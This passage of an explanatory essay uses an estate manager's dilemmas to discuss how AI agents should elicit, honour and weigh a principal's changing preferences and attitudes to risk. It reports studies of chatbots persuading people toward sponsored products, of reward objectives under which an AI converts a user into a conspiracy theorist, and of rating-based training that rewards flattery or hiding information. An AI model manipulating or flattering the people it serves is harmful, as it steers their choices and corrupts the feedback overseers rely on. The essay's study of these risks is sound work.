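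None of the five models tended to volunteer technical explanations. They showed examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already asked about. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and spent its effort on searching instead.

These percentages depend on how the researchers sorted the features. They used a formula based on past purchases, so every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can have a preference about a book's author. The broader finding, that searching harder doesn't make up for preferences the shopper hasn't formed, depends less on such oddities.

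Training may work better than prompting. Kim and colleagues rewarded small language models for each new wish that a simulated user discovered. The trained models learned to offer several options while the user was vague and to refine one as the user's wishes became more definite. They generally uncovered about 10% more wishes than the best alternatives. On all three tasks, a model that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions did slightly worse than the same model without that training.

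Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained one, a difference of one person in groups of about 25. Users of the trained model spent no more time than the others and were more satisfied early on, but some found its options overwhelming.

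### Does showing the options shape the taste?

The manager chose the three strips. If he had left out the asters, the owner might have sincerely decided she liked pale pink. An agent that helps someone form a preference has some influence over which one she forms, so it's fair to ask whether the preference is still hers.

Neither CoShop nor Kim and colleagues' simulations can test this case, because their simulated people have hidden preferences from the start. The agent may fail to uncover those preferences, but it can't replace them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction, which would give the agent more influence.

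*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured such influence on 2,012 people who were choosing an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick one by chance. When people used a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. When they used a chatbot that showed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, not significantly more than with the search page. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

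This is mildly reassuring about an agent that shows examples and describes them plainly, but worrying about one that argues for its favourite. However, the experiment varied the sales talk and the order of the books, and people could still look for something else. The owner can't choose a strip that nobody planted, so leaving options out may matter more than the order in which they are shown.

Given the e-book experiment, it would be a weak defence for the manager to say that she is happy with the result. Participants could give up their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored, and the share keeping it fell by only about five percentage points. People can be content with a choice that somebody else steered, so an agent judged by the principal's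 satisfaction could steer her towards whatever he finds easiest to provide.

Doing nothing would still influence her, since a green border would shape her taste too. He can influence her less by picking strips that differ widely, including one he wouldn't have chosen himself, and by telling her what he left out, as with the builders' quotations. He should also keep his opinion to himself until she has given hers, unless she asks for it.

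Her choice in October may not last either. Simon (2008) reports findings suggesting that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by those preferences in later decisions. The manager could plant asters in half the garden and leave the rest until she has come home and spent an autumn with them.

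## Which wishes count when the principal's preferences change?

In January, the owner leaves the manager a note that reads "No shooting parties, whatever I say later." In August she writes to ask for one in October, for her brother's birthday. She remembers the note and tells him to ignore it.

She gave the manager clear instructions in both January and August, so this time he doesn't need to predict what she wants. The law of agency seems to favour the August instructions, since a competent principal can give her agent new instructions whenever she likes. But she presumably knew that in January, and she added "whatever I say later" to stop him from relying on that rule.

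### Why she changed her mind

What he should do depends a good deal on what happened between January and August.

She may have changed her instructions because she learned something. Suppose she banned the parties because guests used to leave wounded pheasants in the hedges, and her brother now wants to shoot clay pigeons. She cares about the pheasants as much as ever, and would have agreed in January if he had suggested it. Her two instructions don't really conflict, so the manager can book the clay pigeon shoot.

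Her tastes may have changed. After a summer among people who shoot, she finds she rather enjoys shooting and minds less about the pheasants, although nothing she believed in January was false.

She may have lost the capacity to judge the matter, for a week because of a fever or permanently because of dementia. Or the manager may have changed her mind himself. He likes shooting, and every report he has sent since April has mentioned how much the neighbour earns from it.

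Several of these causes can operate at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which preferences shifted with hunger, scarcity and age. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preference was weak. The paper distinguishes a person's immediate wants from her practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The owner may want a party in August and still hold the values that led her in January to ban parties.

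*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when a person's moral judgments shift over time, the reason for the shift should determine whether an AI system follows it. The later judgment may be better formed than the earlier one, or the person may have stopped considering all the information. So the manager should first ask the owner what has changed since January. She may not know, though, particularly if his reports caused the change.

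### Present wishes and earlier commitments

The simplest position is that only present wishes count. When he was young, the philosopher Derek Parfit strongly wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. He thought it absurd to suppose that this wish gave him a reason to write poems years later, when he no longer wanted to. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, adds that if past desires kept their force, a prudent person would have to keep track of how long she had wanted each thing.

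Franklin-Hall also argues for following a competent person's latest values, on the grounds that values are judgments about what is worthwhile and people can revise their judgments. To weigh her old values against her new ones is to ignore that she has made up her mind.

This supports the August request, but it doesn't fully address the January note, in which she told the manager how to treat her later wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a fast-food meal.

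People sometimes know in advance when their judgment will be poor, which is a reason to honour their earlier commitments. Suppose an owner leaves her agent a note saying not to allow parties on her land, "whatever I say later". If her brother talks her into a party every August and she hates it every October, her August request is exactly what she wrote the note to prevent. If she wrote it to protect a flock of sheep that she has since sold, the note no longer has a purpose. A commitment seems to deserve more weight the better its author foresaw the circumstances in which she would want to break it. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, so "whatever I say later" adds less authority than the owner probably intended.

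### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew developed a third position while deciding whether to adopt a child. On balance he preferred to remain childless, but he knew that becoming a parent might reverse that preference. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he suggests treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and may give its own values somewhat more weight. It must also give some weight to future selves, who will live with the result, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefit it.

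Suppose a party is worth −60 by the owner's January values, 50 by her August values and 20 by the values she will probably have next year. With equal weights, the average is

(−60 + 50 + 20) / 3 ≈ 3.3,

so the manager should hold the party. But perhaps her earlier self gave up ten years of income from shooting so that wildlife could return to the woods. If he doubles the weight on January for that reason, the average becomes

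(−120 + 50 + 20) / 4 = −12.5,

and he should refuse.

Pettigrew admits that his account leaves the weights largely open. That is tolerable for someone deciding about his own life, but more worrying for an agent, who could choose whichever weights give the answer he wants. Adding the numbers for different selves also requires putting them on one scale, which is harder than it was for two guesses about the owner's present wishes.

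The idea that earlier selves' sacrifices count is useful even without the arithmetic. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, considers a woman who left her estate to her family in her will but now, with fairly advanced dementia, wants to leave everything to a charity. Her earlier selves built up the estate, so they have some claim over it. He finds it harder to see what the earlier selves of a lifelong atheist sacrificed that would entitle them to refuse her the priest she wants on her deathbed.

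### Former values in dementia

Dementia is the hardest case because the later self may be unable to understand what the earlier self cared about. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described Margo, who has serious, permanent dementia and appears happy. Suppose that years ago she refused treatment for any life-threatening illness she might develop once she had dementia. She now has such an illness and asks the doctors to treat her.

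Dworkin distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. He thought that once she can no longer form a view of her whole life, others should follow the views she held when she could. On that account, the earlier refusal prevails. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, so losing dignity or privacy doesn't harm her if she can no longer care about them.

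The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two. In her later work, she argued that a person's present outlook prevails as long as the person can still care about things in a sustained way, and that others should turn to the person's former values only after that ability is lost.

Franklin-Hall objects to Jaworska's view with the example of Ms Bell, who has dementia and happily gives heirlooms to her neighbours, though she used to think it important to keep them in the family. Suppose she stops caring about that at 85 but still cares about pleasing people. On that view, keeping the heirlooms in the family is then no longer one of her interests. If by 88 she can't care about anything, it becomes one of her interests again. It would be strange for the same value to lapse for three years and then return because she stopped caring about something else.

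He proposes asking whether the person is answerable for dropping each former value. She is answerable if she can still understand what she valued and why, even if she let the value fade without thinking about it. A contented father who once meant to remain a bachelor can still see the appeal of bachelorhood, so he has changed his mind. If Ms Bell can no longer grasp why heirlooms mattered, the disease caused the change, and the old value keeps some authority. Her pleasure in giving also counts, so a relative has to weigh it against the old value.

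Franklin-Hall would weigh them by imagining Ms Bell as she was just before her illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing she was about to live it. The problem, as with substituted judgment, is that the answer may depend on how we imagine her. But Franklin-Hall's question about answerability is easier to use than Dworkin's or Jaworska's general test of her mental abilities, because it concerns one value at a time.

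Pettigrew is more reluctant to override present desires. He accepts that dementia can make someone's beliefs about consequences less reliable, so she may need help working out how to achieve her goals, but he doubts that it makes the goals themselves less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with lifelong cognitive disabilities, where carers explain consequences but are rarely tempted to impose different goals. The comparison is a good reason not to treat people with dementia as reduced versions of themselves. However, Ms Bell's case is difficult because, unlike most of the club's members, she used to hold values that conflict with her present ones. Her daughter might let her give away most things and put the few irreplaceable ones out of reach.

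In August, the owner can explain why she opposed shooting and why she has changed her mind, so her request is a genuine revision by Franklin-Hall's test. If she sent it during a fever, the manager should wait until she is well and ask again.

### What people want for themselves and for others

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues gave 1,445 Americans a case like Margo's. Each participant read about themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin. In the case, the person first says whether they would want treatment for a serious physical illness if they ever had severe cognitive decline. Decades later, they have Alzheimer's disease and an illness that would be fatal without treatment, and they ask for the opposite. The table gives the share of participants who followed the later wish.

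| Whose treatment | Later wish was to be treated | Later wish was to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Self | 59% | 54% |

Participants were more likely to hold themselves to an earlier wish than to hold someone else to one. Even for themselves, a majority followed the later wish, giving it more weight than Dworkin would allow. Participants were also more likely to think that the other person was still their "true self" than that they themselves would be. In most conditions, those who thought the true self remained were more willing to follow the later wish.

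The study's design may explain part of the difference between decisions for oneself and for a stranger. Someone deciding for herself had just stated the earlier preference and still held it, so she already favored one side of the conflict between the earlier and later preferences. The stranger's earlier preference was chosen at random, and participants might not have shared it. Participants also watched a thirty-second nature video to represent the passing of decades.

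Still, an agent is in the same position as the participants who decided for a friend or a stranger. If the result carries over to other decisions, agents will tend to abandon a principal's earlier instructions more readily than she would have wanted when she gave them. That gives the manager some reason to take the January note seriously, though a survey about dementia and death is fairly weak evidence for decisions about a party.

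### How stable are treatment preferences?

Following an earlier instruction is safer if people seldom change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable. But *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences during the study.

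These figures depend heavily on how often researchers asked. In the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who had changed their answer. This is partly arithmetic, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once. Suppose every patient has a 15% chance of changing their answer each time they are asked again. If researchers ask twice, 15% will have changed. If they ask seven times, the most in any of the studies, 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%, will have changed, although the patients are no more changeable.

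The length of a study made no detectable difference, which suggests that many of the changes were temporary swings rather than a slow drift. Individual studies linked changes to recent hospital stays, depression, hopelessness and a poor understanding of the illness. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A doctor who simply followed such a patient's latest wish would be acting on a mistake that a conversation might have corrected.

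Some broad aims seem steadier. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on extending their lives was stable in only 61% of them, but the importance of being comfortable and of remaining independent was stable in 86%. However, Murali and colleagues found no general difference in stability between patients' overall goals and their wishes about particular treatments, so a proxy can't assume that a broad goal will last. Most of the research also concerns a narrow group. Participants in the studies reviewed in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) were mostly white older people living at home in North America or Europe.

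### When the agent can change the principal

Franklin-Hall sets manipulation aside, but someone acting for a principal over a whole year has many chances to influence her. Carroll and colleagues built a model to study this. In an assistance game, what the person wants, θ, stays fixed. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, it can change, and the agent's actions can change it. The model has five parts:

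M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind. Each θ in Θ has a reward function, R_θ, which scores every step as she would score it in that state of mind. T gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind, given the present ones and the agent's action.

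The model doesn't distinguish between causes of change. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so learning about clay pigeons and catching a fever can both move the owner from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues think it would be better to model beliefs separately, but doubt that current methods can fully disentangle them from preferences.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he returns to normal. His scores for each action depend on his state of mind:

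| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system tries to satisfy whatever wishes Bob has at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he hates the first one and loves the others. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. So with three or more steps, the system does best by converting him, even though he would object at the start.

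The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person would give higher average scores after the change than she could have without it, the best plan over a long enough period always changes her. Similarly, if an owner who loves shooting is easier to please than one who loves birds, a manager who maximises the owner's satisfaction month by month has a reason to convert her to shooting.

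If the system judges everything by the principal's initial wishes, the result depends on what those wishes were. If Bob starts out normal, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his wishes, it will keep him one. If he drifts back to normal and asks it to stop, it will convert him again, because only his first wishes count. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him for his wishes again at intervals may not help, since a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories.

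Serving a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him to be a poet.

### Eight answers, none of them safe

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an agent could follow.

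| Objective | How it judges each step | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his wishes at that step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By his wishes at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By his wishes at the start | Leaves him as it found him, conspiracy theorist or not | Locks in first wishes, and makes Derek a poet |
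| Natural shifts reward | By the wishes he would have had without the agent | Leaves him alone | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his wishes at that step, but his wishes must develop as they would have without the agent | Leaves him alone | Forbids helpful influence, such as teaching |
| Myopic reward | By his present wishes, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone if normal, but keeps feeding a conspiracy theorist | Misses later harm, and can't plan |
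| Privileged reward | By one set of wishes chosen as correct | Depends on the set chosen | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of wishes he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often forbids everything except doing nothing |

The myopic objective is only a partial remedy. A system that plans one step at a time can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it will still serve clickbait, which pleases a reader now and disappoints him later. A system that plans further ahead would take that disappointment into account, but it would also have time to benefit from changing his preferences.

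ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability: each of the person's possible selves must expect to do at least as well as if the agent had done nothing. In symbols, a plan π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ.

Among the plans that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Bob's natural self scores each conspiracy theory 110 below doing nothing, so any plan that shows him one fails. The owner's January self would also veto the party, even if her August self and all her later selves wanted it.

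ParetoUD is too cautious for most agents, and "doing nothing" may not be well defined for an estate manager, whose inaction would let the barn roof rot. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD often allows no action at all, and suggest that in such cases developers should consider whether to build the system.

A defender of real-time reward could say that converting Bob was right because he ends up happy, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up scores from different selves. One might also expect the natural Bob, if he really objected, to have scored the first conspiracy theory low enough to outweigh the later pleasure. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

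Another of their examples suggests that no better formula exists. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she always wants to be nudged. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob. The difference must depend on something outside the scores, such as the value of exercise or the truth of what Bob comes to believe. This analysis also assumes that the agent knows every self's wishes perfectly, which no real agent does.

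Real systems resemble some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems trained over long periods on clicks, and final reward to chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers. Training on such ratings can reward a chatbot for flattering the rater or hiding information. The match is approximate, and Carroll and colleagues also list chatbot training as an example of the myopic objective.

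### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) concludes that if a system forms people's preferences, then satisfying the preferences they reveal shapes those people instead of serving them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and examines how strongly aligned systems interact with social networks and a changing environment.

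Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should regulate how people's preferences develop instead of searching for the right self to satisfy. Changes in preferences should remain coherent, rest on good information, survive the person's own reflection and not come from manipulation. In a later version, also called *Constructive Alignment* (2026), they describe influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and aim for responsible practice rather than guaranteed neutrality.

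This seems right about the manager, whose reports will affect the owner's tastes however he writes them. It also helps with Bob and Diana, because it draws attention to how each of them changed. But Bob the conspiracy theorist might reflect at length and endorse what happened to him, so someone still has to decide whose reflection counts and what good information is. Carroll and colleagues had already pointed out that their model can't directly express a preference about being influenced, and suggested adding such preferences.

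### Rules the manager can use

A cooling-off period is the cheapest safeguard. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner will be glad of the party next spring, which would make it worth 40, and a 40% chance that she will regret it, which would make it worth −100. Agreeing at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16, and refusing is worth 0. Now suppose he asks her to confirm in two weeks. She always confirms a request she will be glad of, withdraws three in four of those she would regret, and loses 3 from the delay. Waiting is then worth

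0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 100 − 3 = 11.

This works against temporary influences, such as a fever, a bad mood or a persuasive brother, but not against lasting ones, as the chatbot's sales talk for sponsored books seemed to be. Like the final-reward objective, the calculation also scores the party by what she will think next spring, which is reasonable only if the manager isn't trying to change what she will think.

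Binding instructions are riskier, because the people who give them can't foresee everything. They work better with a reason, an end date and a way to override them. If the owner had written "No shooting parties this year, because my brother always talks me into them; if I ask for one, make me ask again a month later and tell you why", the manager would know what to do about August. He would also know that the reason doesn't apply if her brother has emigrated. Alice could tell her assistant to delay fast-food orders by an hour instead of refusing them for ever.

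Scheduled reviews suit slow changes of taste. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when a decision is needed, instead of relying on wishes written years before. But frequent questions also pick up temporary changes of mind, so the manager shouldn't reverse a long-standing policy every time the owner's answer changes. He could review her instructions every three months and after any large event, such as a bereavement, and make an irreversible change only if she gives the same answer twice. Reviews won't reveal his influence on her, because she will sincerely report whatever he has led her to want.

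The manager needs a rule against influencing the owner in ways she wouldn't endorse, and he should apply it before the influence has changed what she wants. The usual excuse for such influence is that she will be glad afterwards. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) tests this reasoning on a story about an old circus clown who is grateful that his father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. Howard argues that the father could not justify the act by predicting that gratitude, because the act helped to produce it. He would have to consider how his son would feel in every relevant future, including the one where his legs were never broken. Similarly, the owner might be glad of the shoots if the manager talked her into them, but just as glad of the quiet woods if he didn't, so her gladness afterwards is not a reason to talk her into them.

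In practice, he can ask himself whether he would be willing to tell her in advance what he was doing and why. She would probably accept "I'll send you the figures for and against shooting", but not "I'll mention the neighbour's income every month until you come round". Carroll and colleagues' tired Diana is a problem for this rule, because she would refuse a nudge she would later welcome. Diana can solve this by giving the trainer permission on a day when she feels well. This is another use for a binding instruction.

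If the manager has been praising the neighbour's shoots since April, he should say so in his reply to the August letter. He should also remind the owner why she wrote the note, and suggest she talk it over with someone who doesn't shoot. If she still wants the party two weeks later, he should hold it.

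## Whose attitude to risk should the agent use?

Even when the manager knows exactly what the owner wants, he may not know how much to risk for it. In September a merchant offers 10,000 for her barley. If the manager stores it until spring, it is equally likely to fetch 16,000 or 6,000, which averages 11,000. The owner and her brother both prefer more money to less and agree about the odds, but she might sell now while her brother would wait.

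Someone who accepts a lower average result to avoid a bad one is risk-averse. The usual explanation is that extra money matters less the more you have. Dropping from 10,000 to 6,000 might hurt the owner more than rising to 16,000 would please her, in which case selling has the higher expected utility.

But people can also be cautious about things they value just as much however many they already have. Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 species. At another she will see either 100 or none, with equal chances. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, because she would see 50 species there on average, but Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first.

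The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows for this. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives each person a risk function, r, as well as values and probabilities. With two possible outcomes, a gamble is worth

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of doing better counts for only a quarter.

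Suppose the owner and her brother value every outcome alike, with each extra pound worth as much as the last, but differ in their attitudes to risk. He is risk-neutral, so storing the barley is worth 6,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 11,000 to him, and he stores it. She has r(p) = p², so storing it is worth 6,000 + 0.25 × 10,000 = 8,500 to her, and she sells.

This complicates the lottery that put Bangkok at 0.75 on the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If that traveller had the owner's risk function, Bangkok would be worth only 0.75² ≈ 0.56, and the rest of the 0.75 would reflect a dislike of gambling. Combining the value of an outcome and the attitude to risk in a single number does no harm if the manager has learned that number from the owner's choices between similar gambles. But if he has learned what she likes by asking her or reading her accounts, averaging over her possible utility functions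 won't tell him how cautious to be.

### One repair or a hundred?

Suppose 100 small repairs come up during the year, and each independently has an even chance of saving the owner 200 or costing her 100. A repair saves her 50 on average, but the cautious owner values it at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. A manager who applies her attitude to each repair separately will make none of them.

All 100 together have an expected gain of 5,000. She loses money overall only if 33 or fewer succeed, which happens about once in 2,300 times. If he applies the same risk function to the total, the answer changes quickly:

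| Repairs judged together | Average gain | Worth to the cautious owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 4,150 |

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that it is hard to justify refusing one such bet while accepting many. Suppose the owner would refuse a single repair however the earlier ones had gone. She would then refuse the last of a hundred repairs. That makes the ninety-ninth the last one, so she would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. But this argument assumes that she judges each repair as if it were the only one left, and an owner who cares about her bank balance at the end of the year has no reason to judge them that way.

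The manager should therefore judge the repairs together, because all the gains and losses go into the same account and he will face the whole series. Before doing so, he should check three things.

The repairs may not be independent. Suppose the same builder does them all, and there is a 10% chance that he is incompetent and every repair fails. The average gain is still 3,500, but the owner now loses 10,000 if he is incompetent, so the bundle is worth only about 1,460 to her.

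The money may also run out. If the account holds 300 and she can't borrow, there is about a 24% chance that early failures will empty it before the good results arrive. With 1,000, the chance is less than 1%. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in AI agents, whose best course of action changes when running out of resources would end the task.

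Finally, one decision may be much larger than the rest. The barley could bring in 5,000 more or less than its average, while the total from all 100 repairs typically varies by about 1,500. The repairs can't offset a bad barley price, so the owner's caution still matters for the barley decision.

### The moral proxy problem

A company that sells estate-management software would face far more than 100 repairs. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) assumes that today's artificial agents are not morally responsible for what they do, so they must be acting as proxies for people. It is often unclear whether an agent stands in for its user, for whoever would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of such agents behave. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

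In one of Thoma's examples, a computerised rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral system always chooses it. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds their choice even harder to object to if the chance of saving three is only 34%, though risk neutrality still requires the gamble because it saves 1.02 people on average.

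A designer has to settle all such cases at once. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The chance is in fact one in 2,300, the same as for the repairs, because each gamble saves either two more people than the safe choice or one fewer. At this scale, insisting on the safe choice looks unreasonable.

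Driving gives the same result. Suppose a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it moves over. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average, and moving over would kill 200.

An agent acting for its user should sometimes be cautious, and an agent acting for its designer should be risk-neutral. According to Thoma, designers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected value of an objective, which tacitly favours the designer's attitude to risk over the user's. A cautious user wouldn't agree to a risk-neutral agent as a way of coordinating with others, because other people's agents don't affect the odds her own agent faces.

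This is a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what an agent does. It seems unfair to blame the designers of cautious cars for the extra deaths, since they were following their users' attitudes. It also seems unfair to blame a local coordinator when a risk-neutral rescue system saves nobody, since she would have chosen to save one person for certain. Thoma argues that anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from her own point of view, and these claims can't all be met.

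Users are closer to any harm and have to live with the memory of it, and reasonable people disagree about risk. These considerations favour letting users choose their own settings. On the other hand, designers determine the total number of deaths, and whether a particular user's car ever encounters a dangerous situation is partly luck. Thoma suspects the right answer varies from case to case.

The answer could depend partly on who gains and who loses. The estate owner's successful repairs pay for her failed ones. But suppose a company's software makes one such bet for each of 100,000 savers. Together they gain almost exactly 5 million, but about 50,000 of them lose 100 each and nobody repays them. The case for the designer's viewpoint seems much weaker here. It is stronger for the rescue centre, because people who don't yet know which accident they will be in have a better chance of rescue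 if the centre always gambles.

### When the agent knows the owner's attitude

Philosophers disagree about whether the manager should sell the barley if he knows that the owner would. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three positions: he may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including his own; he must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality; or he must defer to hers.

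The case for deferring to the principal's attitude to risk depends on whether that attitude is part of what she wants or only her way of pursuing it. Suppose the manager stores the barley against her inclination and gets 16,000 for it. If she values security for its own sake, he deprived her of something she cared about, even though the gamble paid off. But if she is cautious only as a way of getting money, she got everything she wanted. Thoma compares this second kind of caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for her would not have to copy.

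Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes the same dispute in medicine. Dr Makins, the philosopher it discusses, wants doctors to defer to patients' attitudes to risk because these reflect what patients value about their options. Buchak disagrees with him about what these attitudes are, but still thinks we should defer to them.

The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks an agent may be more cautious than the person he acts for, because the agent would feel responsible if things went badly. Thoma points out that this leaves unclear why the agent may be more cautious but never bolder.

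It seems right for a manager acting on instructions to defer to the owner, whichever account is correct. The law of agency requires him to follow her lawful wishes about both methods and results. But he needs to know which attitude to risk she wants him to use, which may not be her own. Thoma notes that a cautious person might be happy for someone bolder to act for her, and some people presumably hire fund managers for that reason.

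### Buchak's default

The manager often won't know the owner's attitude to risk. Buchak considers an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly helps a pulled muscle. You might choose either for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, because you can't subject him to a risk that you aren't sure he would take.

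Her Risk Principle generalises this. You should use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The attitude must be reasonable because someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be perfectly consistent but is too cautious to be a guide. So if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should apply the heat.

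Buchak thinks that when you choose for a stranger, you should treat attitudes to risk differently from tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy the stranger chocolate. But if most people would take a risk and a sizeable minority would not, the majority's preference doesn't give you enough reason to take it for the stranger.

She argues for caution by considering what you could say to the person afterwards. If you apply heat to a pulled muscle, "it might have been a spasm" sounds like a poor excuse for causing him intense pain. If you apply ice to a spasm, "heat might have made it much worse" is a good answer. Worse results should get more weight because they need a stronger justification, but you shouldn't consider only the worst case, because better results still need some justification.

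Thoma objects that Buchak hasn't explained why people can fault an agent for being too bold but not for being too cautious. The shoulder example shows that we make this distinction, but not that we should. An owner whose manager always took the safe price could reasonably complain after ten years of lost income.

Buchak has since offered another reason. She argues that choosing a gamble for someone resembles distributing benefits among the different people she might become, and that the worst-off of them deserve special concern. Thoma replies that this would seem to favour caution even when the person's attitude to risk is known. In a recent talk, Buchak (2026) uses the comparison with distribution to derive principles for both known and unknown attitudes.

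Pettigrew mainly objects that the Risk Principle ignores inconclusive evidence. The manager may have excellent but inconclusive evidence that the owner likes risk, perhaps because she has twice put money into racehorses. Under the principle, he must still treat her as very cautious. Pettigrew would take the evidence into account, but give the possibility that she is cautious more weight than the evidence alone supports.

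One simple way to do this is to count the cautious possibility double. Suppose the owner is risk-neutral, with r(½) = 0.5, or cautious, with r(½) = 0.25. If the chance that she is cautious is one in three, doubling it gives the two possibilities equal weight. The average of r(½) is then 0.375, so storing the barley is worth 9,750 and he should sell. If the chance is only one in twenty, the average is about 0.476, so storing is worth about 10,760 and he should wait. This keeps Buchak's verdict about sizeable minorities without letting a remote possibility determine the choice.

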